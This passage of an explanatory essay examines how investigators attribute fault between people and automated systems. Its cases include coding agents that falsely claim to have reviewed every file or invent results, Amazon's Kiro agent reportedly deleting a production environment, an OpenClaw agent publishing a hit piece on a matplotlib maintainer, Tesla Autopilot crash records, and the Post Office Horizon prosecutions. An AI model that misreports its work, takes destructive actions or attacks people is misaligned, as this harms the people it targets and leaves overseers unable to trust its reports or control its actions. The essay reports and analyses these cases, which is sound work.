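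A confession is most useful as a lead when it names something an investigator can look up, such as a file, a command or a token. If the agent says it found the token in a particular file, the investigator can open the file and ask the hosting company for every use of that token. An investigator has most reason to doubt a claim that would end the search, such as the agent's claim to Lemkin that a rollback was impossible. Lemkin could test that claim by trying a rollback, and if he had believed it instead, SaaStr might have lost its data.

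### How often agents misreport their work

In 2025 Transluce, a non-profit research lab, reported that OpenAI's model o3 described running code that it could not have run. Claude showed a related fault later that year when it invented results in the espionage campaign. Newer models also misreport what they have done.

In a separate sample of 435 work reports from real coding sessions, Yang and colleagues found that 162 (37%) contained at least one claim that the agent's records contradicted or did not support. They then built a checker with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra that compares each claim in a report with the earlier transcript. The checker scored 93% on a measure that penalises both missed cases and false alarms, about 13 points higher than the same model scored when simply asked to find unfaithful claims. An investigator with many reports to read would therefore do better to tell the model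 which kinds of error to look for.

Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues tested one kind of false report more closely in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026). They asked agents built on 12 models to review collections of files, all small enough to fit in the model's input. A file counted as covered if the agent's tools returned at least one line found only in that file. In 774 of 1,140 runs, the agent missed at least one file.

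In 409 of those incomplete runs, the agent explicitly claimed to have reviewed everything, and in another 213 it did not mention the gap. Together, these make up 80% of the incomplete runs. The models misled in different ways. Grok-4.6 made an explicit false claim in 10% of its incomplete runs and did not mention the gap in 66%. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 59% and 0%. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that had read every file.

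These are false claims to have done useful work. They show that an agent can misreport the true record even when that record is in its input. They do not show how often an agent confesses to damage it did not cause, which may happen more often or less often.

### Two accounts of the Kiro outage

In February 2026, the Financial Times, citing four unnamed people, reported that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had caused a 13-hour interruption to an Amazon cloud service in mid-December 2025. According to TechTarget, one of the newspaper's sources said that Kiro had decided the best course was to "delete and recreate the environment". According to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*, another said that the engineers had let the agent resolve an issue without intervention.

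Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption affected only Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, and only in one region. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro by default asks for authorisation before it acts, but that the engineer had a role with broader permissions than expected.

These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because Amazon explained why the deletion was possible and the newspaper's source described who chose it. If Kiro chose to delete the environment and a narrower role would have blocked the deletion, both the choice and the permissions were causes. In its statement, Amazon did not deny that an AI tool was involved. The Decoder reports that Amazon called the tool's involvement "a coincidence" and said the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or manual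 action.

Employees said that Amazon treated its AI tools as an extension of the operator and gave them the same permissions, according to *Tech giant blames ‘user error, not AI error’ for incident in December*, a copy of the newspaper's report. An ordinary access log might therefore show only the engineer's role, so it could not settle who or what was responsible.

| Question | Record that could answer it |
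|---|---|
| Who chose to delete the environment? | Kiro's transcript, with the engineer's instruction and the agent's plan |
| Did the engineer approve that step? | Kiro's approval requests and its settings at the time |
| Would the intended permissions have stopped it? | The history of the engineer's role |

If the engineer had typed "delete the environment and rebuild it", it would be fair for Amazon to call the incident user error. If the engineer had asked Kiro to repair a fault and Kiro had proposed the deletion, the choice would have started with the agent, even if the engineer then approved it. If the settings allowed Kiro to go ahead without asking, perhaps no person considered that step. The employees also said that the engineers had not needed a second person's approval, which is normally required. That would be a failure of Amazon's procedures, whether the engineer or Kiro chose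 the command.

According to TechRadar, Amazon wrote an internal report on the cause but never published it. Amazon also said it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. To test that, it would have to compare the failure rates of changes made with and without such tools, ideally for changes of similar difficulty.

### Who ordered the attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026, an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain matplotlib, closed the proposal, and the account replied with a link to a blog post attacking him (Willison, 2026). The post accused Shambaugh of "gatekeeping", according to 404 Media, which called the post's author an "alleged AI agent". The agent used the name MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw.

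Shambaugh set out three explanations for the hit piece in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. Shambaugh put the odds at 75% that the agent wrote it on its own, 20% that the agent's operator ordered or approved it, and 5% that a person pretending to be an agent wrote it. These odds are the personal judgement of the attack's target, but Shambaugh published the evidence for each explanation.

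An earlier post by Shambaugh, reproduced in the AI Incident Database's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026), shows that the account was active on GitHub at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours. It published the attack eight hours into that period. A person working alone could hardly have kept up that schedule, so the timing is good evidence that software was running the account.

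The timing is much weaker evidence about whether the agent was acting on orders. The operator could have typed "write a post attacking him" at any point in those first eight hours, and the agent would then have carried on as before. The 59-hour block is about equally likely with or without such a message, so its likelihood ratio between the first two explanations is close to 1. Shambaugh also plotted activity by time of day, which might have suggested the operator's time zone, but much of the activity was a response to other people, so the plot probably reflected when American users were awake.

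The agent wrote posts of about 1,000 words in quick succession, with invented facts and a style typical of AI. These features help rule out a human author, but an agent would write the same way if someone had told it to attack.

About six days after the attack, the operator came forward anonymously in a statement on the agent's blog and described the agent as a social experiment. The statement's location shows that its author could post to the blog, but not that the author was telling the truth. The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it before publication, but someone who had ordered it would have had good reason to say the same. One sentence reads, "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". It stands between two denials, so the operator probably left out a "not", but an investigator should ask the operator whether that is what happened.

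The operator also described instructions that make it less clear who ordered the post. The agent was told to blog frequently about its work and document its dealings with people on GitHub. When the agent mentioned a comment, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me". A post about a rejected proposal fits these instructions, although they do not call for a personal attack. If the operator's account is true, the post is an action that the agent derived from an ambiguous instruction.

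The agent's personality file could explain the hostile tone. OpenClaw calls this file SOUL.md and gives it to the model as part of its instructions. The operator's copy included a description of the agent as a "scientific programming God" and instructions not to "stand down" if it was right and not to be "an asshole". Shambaugh noted that the agent had published a copy that matched except for a few missing lines at the end. This is weak corroboration because the operator could post to the agent's blog.

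OpenClaw's standard version of the file invites the agent to edit it, and the operator did not know when the line about not standing down had appeared. Some lines contain spelling mistakes that suggest a human wrote them, while others read like AI writing. If the operator wrote the hostile lines, the operator helped cause the attack even without ordering it. If the agent added them, the operator's fault would lie more in failing to supervise the agent. Dated versions of the file could distinguish these cases, but without the matching tool calls they might not show who made each change.

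The agent commented that, after the matplotlib incident, its operator had told it not to waste effort arguing with maintainers. That supports the operator's account. But in the same comment the agent seemed to describe itself as its own operator, and Shambaugh sensibly gave the comment little weight.

Two weaker clues conflict on whether an operator was behind the attack. The attack stayed online after the agent published an apology, which suggests that nobody was paying much attention. But somebody created a cryptocurrency named after the agent within two hours of the story spreading, which could have given an operator a motive to stage the attack. Shambaugh thought unrelated opportunists had probably created it.

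The best evidence would have been the session transcript with the operator's messages. According to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026), the operator deleted the agent's virtual machine and server. The operator had also switched between models from several providers, so no single company had the whole history, but the provider whose model wrote the post may have kept the input for that request. A recent order from the operator should appear in that input, unless OpenClaw had replaced that part of the conversation with a summary.

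### Posting rhythms on Moltbook

To support the third explanation, Shambaugh cited an estimate that 54% of activity on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in late January 2026, came from humans posing as bots. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026), the source of the figure, measured how irregularly agents posted, not how much of the activity came from humans posing as bots.

Many Moltbook agents run on OpenClaw, which wakes them at set intervals to check the site. Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at fairly regular intervals, while a person who prompted it would disturb the rhythm. Li measured this with the coefficient of variation of the time between an agent's posts:

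$$\text{CoV}=\frac{s}{\bar{x}}$$

Here, $\bar{x}$ is the average gap and $s$ is their standard deviation. An agent with gaps of 3, 4, 4 and 5 hours scores about 0.2. An agent with gaps of 0.5, 1, 2 and 20.5 hours scores well above 1.

Li collected 226,938 posts from a 14-day period and scored the 9,838 agents that had posted at least five times. Of these, 15.3% scored below 0.5, which Li called autonomous, and 29.9% fell between 0.5 and 1. The other 54.8% scored above 1, which Li called human-influenced, though this doesn't mean that a person wrote the posts. The 54.8% is a share of the agents Li could score, not of all activity, and the method excluded 82% of the agents that posted.

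Li also traced the origins of six themes that had attracted press attention, including claims of consciousness and a religion about crustaceans. None began with an agent that scored as clearly autonomous. Li concluded that people had probably staged most of this behaviour through their agents. That conclusion depends heavily on whether irregular timing indicates human involvement.

An agent may post irregularly for many innocent reasons. *Autoreflection* (2026) lists replies to mentions, limits on how often an agent can use the site, a laptop shutting down and an owner running out of credit. An agent can also check the site and decide not to post. If it decides independently at each check and posts with probability $p$, its score will tend towards $\sqrt{1-p}$. An agent that posts at half its checks will score about 0.71, which puts it in the ambiguous group even though nobody prompted it.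 It would have to post at more than three-quarters of its checks to score below 0.5.

Interruptions have a larger effect. Li says Moltbook was offline for 44 hours. If an agent posted exactly every four hours for the rest of the 14 days, that single gap would raise its score to about 1.02, and Li's method would class it as human-influenced. Li describes removing gaps of less than a second but mentions no correction for the shutdown. The shutdown affects the scores only of agents that posted both before and after it, but it could have inflated the 54.8%. In two periods after the restart, Li found much larger shares of autonomous agents, at 47.9% and 39.3%.

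Li used the same shutdown to validate the method. When the site came back, owners had to log their agents in again. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall, and Li took this to mean that agents under human control had returned first. But the shutdown left a long gap in the record of any agent that posted both before it and soon after it, and that gap alone may make the agent's timing score as irregular.

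Li's account of the shutdown is also inconsistent. Elsewhere, Li writes that agents running on a schedule resumed before human operators did. The start and end times Li gives are almost 68 hours apart, not 44, and Li counts some comments from a day when the site was supposedly offline. Li completed the work in under three weeks with extensive help from AI tools, and warns that errors may remain.

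Li had no posts known to be prompted or unprompted on which to test the method, so he or she checked the timing scores against promotional language and the owners' Twitter accounts, and found no relation to either. Li interprets this as a sign that the three measures capture different aspects of human influence, but it could equally mean that at least one of them doesn't measure human influence.

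*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 of the most active Moltbook agents and classed 99 as irregular. Most of these agents acted far too fast for a person, and the busiest had a median gap of 0.012 seconds between actions. This shows that an irregular account can be fully automated. It does not directly contradict Li's figures, because the paper included comments, which Li left out, and used a threshold of 0.7.

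Even a perfect measure of automation would not show who directed a post. *When Agents Talk* (2026) notes that people write the files that shape a Moltbook agent's behaviour, and can set it up to post spam or manipulate others. Li's method would classify such an agent as autonomous if it posted at perfectly regular intervals, even if it was doing exactly what its owner wanted. A post that sounds like the agent's owner also does not prove that the owner ordered it. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Transfer in AI Agents*, compared 10,659 agents with their owners' Twitter accounts and found that agents tended to resemble their owners in topics, values and style, even when the agents' profiles had no public description.

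*Behind the Prompt* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues, 2026) argues that an observer who sees only public information cannot tell from a single post whether an agent wrote it on its own, because a private instruction could always have produced the same post at the same time. The paper allows a partial exception when an agent responds to an unexpected event faster than a person could write an instruction. The agent then probably acted without a new instruction, but its owner might have told it weeks earlier how to respond to events of that kind.

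Timing is more useful for showing that several accounts have a common controller. Li found four accounts that wrote 32% of the comments in the first part of the study. On the 877 posts where at least two of them commented, the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Unrelated agents would be unlikely to comment so close together, so the accounts probably ran from the same script or under the same operator. Li first concludes that one person controlled all four, but later writes that the unusual variety of their comments suggests either several operators or a deliberate effort to vary the content.

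To test whether the rhythm of an agent's posts can also reveal prompting by its owner, researchers would need transcripts that owners agreed to share. OpenClaw records the owner's messages and scheduled tasks, so researchers could sort posts by what led to them, including instructions from earlier sessions, and check whether the prompted agents had higher scores.

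## Tesla crash data and whether Autopilot was driving

After car crashes, people also argue over whether a person or a machine was in control, but the records are often much better than they were for Moltbook. The two main parts of Tesla's Autopilot are cruise control, which manages the car's speed and its distance from the car ahead, and Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Autopilot is a Level 2 system, which means it can steer and control speed at the same time but the driver must supervise it constantly. A crash investigator has to find out whether Autopilot was on, what it did or failed to do, and whether the crash would have happened without it. The car's data is usually enough to settle the first question and much of the second, but seldom the third.

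### What a Tesla records

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025), from a lawsuit over a fatal crash, describes how the data are normally collected and stored. The car's Autopilot computer gathers them into a single file called a snapshot and sends it to Tesla over the air. Tesla's software unpacks the file and spreads the contents across its servers. Staff can look up the data by the ID of the Autopilot computer or the trip, and can use them to make a video of what the car detected and planned. Electrek's *Tesla withheld data, lied, and misdirected police and plaintiffs to avoid blame* (2025) says that the snapshot in this case included camera video, data from the car's event recorder and messages exchanged between the car's components.

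Tesla doesn't receive data from every crash. A car can send data only if it has a mobile connection and an undamaged antenna, according to *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), an analysis by the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). Even then, Tesla mostly receives data only from crashes that set off airbags or similar devices. Only 18% of crashes reported to the police set off airbags, so Tesla may have no data on many crashes.

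The word "engaged" can also be misleading. NHTSA uses "Autopilot" to mean cruise control and Autosteer running together, but a driver can cancel Autosteer by turning the wheel while cruise control stays on. NHTSA found 111 crashes where drivers seemed to have done this by accident. It studied 55 of them in detail, and in 43 the car crashed less than five seconds after the driver overrode the steering. A record that cruise control was on would have been correct even though the car was no longer steering itself.

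### The 30-second rule

Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report certain crashes that involve automated driving or driver assistance. Under NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in force since 16 June 2025, companies must report a crash involving a Level 2 system if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. This requirement applies only if the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an airbag or involved a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. The order counts a failed attempt to switch the system on as engagement.

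The 2025 amendment gave companies five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes. *Supporting Statements Part A* (Roach, 2026), written for NHTSA's request to keep collecting the reports, explains that the agency often took several days to follow up anyway. The order lasts until April 2028, but Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving* reported that NHTSA planned to make the requirement permanent.

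A car at 62 mph covers about half a mile in 30 seconds, so a crash can count even if the driver switched Autopilot off half a mile earlier. This rule is sensible for counting crashes because a company can't leave out a crash just because the system switched off shortly before impact, and nobody has to agree on the cause before reporting it.

But the rule also covers crashes that Autopilot had nothing to do with. A crash in which a lorry runs into the back of a Tesla using Autopilot counts if it is serious enough. NHTSA reviewed 510 Tesla crashes that it learned of through these reports between August 2022 and August 2023, and excluded 197 (39%) from its main categories. Another vehicle was at fault in 82, and 50 either had nothing to do with Autopilot or happened when it wasn't fully engaged. NHTSA could not reach a conclusion about the other 65. It had video and logs for only some of the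 510 crashes and relied mainly on Tesla's descriptions for the rest.

Even a correct count of crashes with Autopilot on would not show that Autopilot makes crashes more likely. Suppose, for illustration, that Tesla owners use Autopilot for 40% of their motorway miles and that it has no effect on safety. About 40% of their motorway crashes would then happen with Autopilot on. To detect an effect, researchers would need to compare crashes per mile with and without Autopilot, on similar roads and in similar conditions.

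NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the web page where the agency publishes crash reports, notes that companies don't have to report how far their cars have travelled. It also says that a company whose cars send back more data may report more crashes because it finds out about more of them. Both are reasons to read headlines such as The Drive's *Tesla Autopilot Crashed Much More Than Other Driver-Assist Systems* with a good deal of caution.

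### Sixteen crashes and the last second

In June 2022, NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2022) reported on 16 crashes in which Teslas hit emergency or road maintenance vehicles. The agency had started with 11, then added six and dropped one because the vehicle in that case had been parked out of traffic with its lights off. All 16 happened on controlled-access highways.

The cars' collision warnings activated just before impact in most of these crashes, and automatic emergency braking intervened in about half. NHTSA also found that, on average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before the first impact.

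Futurism thought this cast doubt on crash reports that had supposedly cleared Autopilot. The concern is reasonable. If Autopilot switches off half a second before a crash, a company could truthfully say that it was off at impact, and most people would wrongly take that to mean Autopilot wasn't involved.

The timing of the shutoff is almost no evidence that Tesla designed Autopilot to switch off to avoid blame. A system that switches off when it meets something it can't handle will also do so very late if it detects the obstacle very late, so the timing is about equally likely on either explanation. Tesla's design documents would be much better evidence of a motive.

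The Drive pointed out that the 30-second rule still captures crashes with these late switch-offs, but it also reported NHTSA's average as "at least 16 separate instances" of them. The average doesn't show that all 16 switch-offs were that late. If Autopilot had stopped controlling the car 0.2 seconds before impact in 12 crashes and 3 seconds before in the other four, the average would still be 0.9 seconds.

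NHTSA was more worried about the drivers, and Fortune (2022) reported that the agency planned to examine whether Autopilot undermined their supervision. In the crashes with video, a driver could have seen the emergency scene for an average of eight seconds. In the 11 crashes with more detailed data, no driver took evasive action between two and five seconds before impact, although the cars recorded that all 11 had their hands on the wheel. A record of hands on the wheel therefore seems to be poor evidence that a driver was watching the road.

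NHTSA's 2024 analysis estimated how long the hazard had been visible in the 109 frontal crashes with enough data. In 59 of them, it had been visible for at least five seconds. The agency concluded that Autopilot had not done enough to keep drivers engaged. Tesla had already filed a recall in December 2023, accepting that Autopilot's controls might be insufficient in some circumstances.

This evidence leaves out attentive drivers who braked in time. Most frontal crashes into a visible obstacle probably involve an inattentive driver, with or without Autopilot. NHTSA partly addressed this problem by comparing Tesla's system with other companies' systems. It found that Tesla was an outlier in combining weak checks on the driver with few limits on the system's use. That is a good reason to suspect the design, but it doesn't show whether the design caused any particular crash.

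### The missing snapshot in Benavides v. Tesla

On the evening of 25 April 2019, George McGee drove a Tesla Model S through a T-junction in Key Largo, Florida, and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The impact pushed the Tahoe into two people standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon, who was 22, and seriously injuring Dillon Angulo. Angulo and Benavides Leon's estate sued Tesla.

From May 2023, they asked Tesla for its crash data and the video it could make from the snapshot. Tesla found footage from the forward camera and some diagnostic logs, but said it could not find a snapshot. It had searched with both identifiers, found nothing, and concluded that the car had never sent one. But the index entry could also have been missing because someone had deleted it or the software had never created it.

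The Florida Highway Patrol still had the car's Autopilot computer and the computer behind its central screen. Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, report that the plaintiffs obtained both in 2024 and hired a hacker known as greentheonly, who had often recovered data from damaged Teslas. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. The hacker objected because this could have triggered a software update and overwritten the evidence.

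The hacker greentheonly worked from an exact copy of the computer's memory. After the crash, the car had sent a snapshot of crash data to Tesla, received an automatic acknowledgement and marked its own copy for deletion. The data were still there, and greentheonly found the key parts within minutes. The acknowledgement showed that Tesla had received the snapshot, not just that the car had created it.

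Tesla then admitted that the snapshot had been on its servers all along. According to Electrek, server logs showed that it had been there since 18:16 Pacific time on the day of the crash. Thadani and Siddiqui put the crash at 9:14 p.m. in Florida, which is 18:14 Pacific time, so the two records fit well. (Electrek dates Tesla's admission to May 2025, but the court's order of 14 April already mentions it.)

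The Autopilot computer was particularly useful because it had mostly been in police custody. The main exception was a visit to a Tesla service centre in June 2019, when a police investigator asked for help extracting the data. The technician there said the data were corrupted, and later swore that the computer had not been switched on that day. Tesla withdrew this testimony after evidence emerged that the computer had transmitted data during the visit.

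The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the snapshot deliberately. A Tesla engineer testified that someone at the company had probably deleted the copy in its central database. Joel Smith, a lawyer for Tesla, said the company had been "clumsy" but had done nothing improper, and that it would "never think about hiding" data that helped its case.

Judge Beth Bloom did not find sufficient evidence that Tesla had withheld the data on purpose, but she ordered the company to pay the plaintiffs' costs of recovering the data. Electrek nevertheless presents the deception as established. The records are very good evidence that Tesla had the file, but much weaker evidence of why it failed to produce it, since even a logged deletion would not show why the file was deleted.

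### What Autopilot and the driver did

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out what the two sides agreed on before trial. McGee had switched on Autopilot, which limited its cruise control to 45 mph on that type of road. He then overrode that limit by pressing the accelerator and reached 62 mph, while Autosteer kept steering.

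The court therefore wrote that Autopilot was engaged "to some degree". The two sides agreed that McGee had not pressed the accelerator more than 20% of the way down, and that Autopilot stays engaged at that level. They disagreed about whether pressing it had disabled Autopilot's speed control and automatic emergency braking. By contrast, Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says* reports that federal investigators found that the driver in a fatal Texas crash had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden Autopilot.

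The table combines the court's times with distances from the video that jurors saw. The times marked "about" in the middle rows assume that the car stayed at 62 mph.

| Before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 66 seconds | The car displays an alert that cruise control will not brake |
| 170 feet, or about 1.9 seconds | The video shows the car detecting a vehicle |
| 1.65 seconds | Autopilot switches itself off and displays an alert |
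| 116 feet, or about 1.3 seconds | The video shows the car detecting a pedestrian |

The plaintiffs also said the car's radar had detected the Tahoe from more than 350 feet away, almost four seconds before impact. The car had detected a stop sign and the end of the road too, but it gave no audible warning and never applied its emergency brakes. Its collision warning and emergency braking can both work at up to 90 mph.

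The court's account of the alerts is slightly inconsistent. It states in one footnote that McGee received no alerts after the one about braking, but in another that an alert accompanied Autopilot's switch-off. Even if there was a later alert, it would hardly have helped, since McGee was reaching for a dropped phone and had only 1.65 seconds left.

McGee told the emergency operator, "I was looking down." McGee also told police about braking after sitting up, but according to the court's summary, McGee did not brake before the collision. An attentive driver could have seen the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, which is 11 seconds at 62 mph.

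The car's records also showed that McGee had received 23 "strikeouts" for inattention in three months, including one on the final trip. Quimbee's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* explains that the car switched Autopilot off if a driver's hands were off the wheel for too long, but the driver could switch it back on straight away by shifting into park and then into drive. McGee often did this. Tesla's records therefore showed both that McGee was misusing Autopilot and that the car's penalty wasn't stopping it.

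### Whether the crash would have happened otherwise

The plaintiffs said that Autopilot had three design defects. Each requires a different comparison with what actually happened.

| Alleged defect | What to compare the crash with |
|---|---|
| Drivers could switch Autopilot back on right after a strikeout | McGee finishing the trip without Autopilot |
| Autopilot worked on roads it was not designed for | McGee driving on this road without Autopilot |
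| The car did not warn or brake when it detected obstacles | The same drive, with a warning or emergency braking |

Tesla has a fairly strong argument about the first two. Alan Moore, an expert for the plaintiffs, accepted that McGee could have been distracted by the phone and hit the Tahoe without Autopilot, as other drivers had run the same stop sign without it. Mary Cummings, another of their experts, said it would be speculative to claim that McGee would not have used the phone.

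These concessions show that the crash could have happened without Autopilot, but they don't show that it probably would have. A driver who has to steer may be less willing to bend down for a phone. McGee also testified to believing that Autopilot would stop for a parked car, and no log from the trip can show how McGee would have driven without that belief.

The third comparison depends more on physics. A car travelling at speed $v$ that slows at a constant rate $a$ needs a distance of

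$$d=\frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop. At 62 mph, with hard braking on a dry road (about 0.8 times the acceleration of gravity), this is about 160 feet. If the car had started to brake a quarter of a second after detecting the Tahoe at 170 feet, it would have hit it at about 18 mph. If it had started at 350 feet, it could have stopped well short.

Emergency braking could probably have made the crash much less severe, but the calculation doesn't show that the system could have recognised the danger in time. Moore never firmly concluded that emergency braking should have activated. Tesla's engineers could run the recorded sensor data through other versions of the software to see when each would have warned or braked. That would help to assess the braking, but not how quickly McGee would have responded to a warning.

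In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% responsible for the crash. This figure is Tesla's share of the fault, not the probability that Autopilot caused the crash. A jury can assign more fault to one party than to the other even if the crash would not have happened without both parties' failures.

The award of about $243 million is even less useful as a measure of what Autopilot contributed. According to Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash*, $200 million of it was punitive, and the other $42.6 million was compensation for the estate and Angulo.

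A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute over the snapshot probably had a significant effect on the jury. But the two experts in Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla's Liability in Crash Case* (2025) didn't attribute the size of the award to that dispute. They were more concerned that Tesla let people use Autopilot on unsuitable roads and did too little to monitor drivers.

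Tesla says McGee was entirely to blame because the law and the owner's manual require the driver to stay in control even when Autopilot is on. Smith argued that the snapshot supports this because it shows that an attentive driver would have had time to react. Tesla also says it should pay no punitive damages because carmakers do not "insure the world against harm" from reckless drivers, according to Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash*.

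McGee's own statements support much of this. McGee accepted that driving safely was the driver's responsibility even with Autopilot on. But NHTSA said in its 2022 review that a driver's misuse doesn't rule out a defect, particularly if the manufacturer could foresee the misuse. Tesla had 23 strikeouts on record for McGee.

Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supported" it (Claims Journal, 2026). Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida. In September, the plaintiffs replied that the jury had heard enough to find that McGee was misled about Autopilot's safety and that defects led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). In November, Tesla was still asking the court to throw out the verdict, arguing that the driver's recklessness, not a defect, caused the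 crash (Curley, 2026, *Tesla Asks 11th Circ. To Vacate $243M Fatal Crash Verdict*).

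## What courts and regulators accept as proof

British courts trusted computer records too readily in the Post Office cases. According to Mayer Brown's *Technology in disputes* (2025), between 1999 and 2015 courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters, the people who run local post office branches. Much of the evidence came from Horizon, the accounting software that the Post Office made subpostmasters use.

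### How a shortfall became a theft

Horizon recorded each branch's sales, payments and cash deliveries, and calculated how much cash and stock the branch should have. If the branch had less, the difference appeared as a shortfall. The Post Office could bring its own prosecutions, and its case usually depended on four steps:

1. Horizon's figure was correct.
2. The branch had therefore lost real money.
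3. The subpostmaster had taken it, and not an assistant or a customer.
4. The subpostmaster had acted dishonestly.

A shortfall is the difference between the cash Horizon calculated a branch should have and the cash somebody counted there. The count can confirm only the second figure. A fault named after the Scottish branch of Dalmellington shows how the first could be wrong. A subpostmaster there recorded a delivery of £8,000 in cash, but the screen didn't clear, so the subpostmaster pressed the key three more times. Horizon logged each of the four key presses as a separate delivery, so its calculated total included £24,000 that had never existed.

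Many subpostmasters also signed accounts that they knew didn't match the cash, because they could not start a new trading period until they had declared a balance. Prosecutors could then add a charge of false accounting. Jo Hamilton, who ran a branch in Hampshire, pleaded guilty to false accounting after the Post Office agreed to drop a theft charge, although its own investigator had found no evidence of theft. Her plea was good evidence that she had signed false figures, but it did little to show that any money was missing, because an honest person who could not explain the shortfall had much the same reason to accept the deal.

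Even a fairly reliable system can produce mostly false accusations. Suppose, using invented figures, that one subpostmaster in 1,000 steals a large sum in a given year, that every theft causes a shortfall, and that software faults cause an equally large shortfall in one honest branch in 500. Among 10,000 branches, there would be 10 thefts and about 20 false shortfalls. Only a third of the shortfalls would come from theft, even though Horizon's accounts would be correct for 99.8% of the honest branches.

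### What the judges found

More than 550 subpostmasters sued the Post Office, which spent over £100 million trying to stop them from proving that Horizon had caused the shortfalls, according to Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council*. In December 2019, in *Bates v Post Office*, Mr Justice Fraser found that faults in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had created them many times. He called the first version of Horizon "not remotely robust" and compared the Post Office's denials to claiming that the earth is flat.

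Fraser also found that staff at Fujitsu, the company that supplied Horizon, could add, change or delete a branch's transactions remotely without the subpostmaster's knowledge. The Post Office had denied this for years. Remote access weakened the first step of the prosecutors' argument, because an entry might not correspond to anything that happened in the branch. It also weakened the third, because someone else might have made an entry under a subpostmaster's name. OpenAI had a similar problem when hundreds of its agents shared credentials.

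In April 2021, in *Hamilton v Post Office*, the Court of Appeal ruled on 42 convictions. For each one, it asked whether Horizon's reliability had been essential to the prosecution, and whether there was independent evidence that money had gone missing. It quashed the 39 convictions where the prosecution had depended on Horizon and upheld the other three. The court criticised the Post Office for treating a figure from an unreliable system as an "incontrovertible loss" and leaving the accused to prove that there had been no loss.

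Parliament quashed hundreds more convictions by statute in 2024. By 30 September 2026, over 14,000 people had received about £1.7 billion in compensation, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. Most had never been convicted but had lost money or their livelihoods. The government has also announced an independent investigation of the software that branches used before Horizon.

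### The presumption that the computer was right

In England and Wales, until 2000, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 required anyone who relied on a computer's output to show that the computer "was operating properly", or that any fault had not affected the accuracy of the output. In 1997, the Law Commission recommended repealing the section. Since its repeal, courts have presumed that a computer was working correctly (Ministry of Justice, *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings*, 2025). If the defendant can show that the software may have been faulty, the prosecution has to prove that it worked.

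This rule is modest in theory, but the organisation that runs the software usually holds the evidence of a fault. Computer Weekly reports that BCS, Britain's professional body for computing, said Horizon defendants had struggled to get the system logs and error reports they needed. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* discusses the case of Seema Misra, whom a jury convicted of theft in 2010. Her lawyers suspected Horizon but could not get enough of its records to show what had gone wrong. Somebody accused of ordering an AI agent to do harm could face the same difficulty if only the provider had the full transcript.

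The old section 69 might not have saved the subpostmasters. The Post Office insisted for years that Horizon worked, and a court might have accepted a witness's assurance that it did. DIGIT, a technology news site, warns of miscarriages of justice if nobody examines the evidence thoroughly or believes the people who work with the technology. A different presumption would not by itself prevent either failure. But a prosecutor who has to prove that a system was reliable at least has a reason to look at its fault records before the trial.

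### Attempts to change the presumption

In 2024, the previous government opposed reform, arguing that it could delay prosecutions because almost all criminal cases rely on computer evidence to some extent. Baroness Kidron, a crossbench peer, replied that if computer evidence is so pervasive, it should not be above the law, according to Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26*.

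The Ministry of Justice asked for evidence in early 2025, and peers took up the issue in the Victims and Courts Bill a year later. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) records a proposal in February to bring back section 69 and another in March, from the Labour peer Baroness Chakrabarti, to abolish the presumption. Her amendment would have let courts admit computer evidence if nobody challenged it, if nobody could reasonably challenge it, or if the court was reasonably satisfied that it was reliable. She withdrew it after the government offered to use court rules instead.

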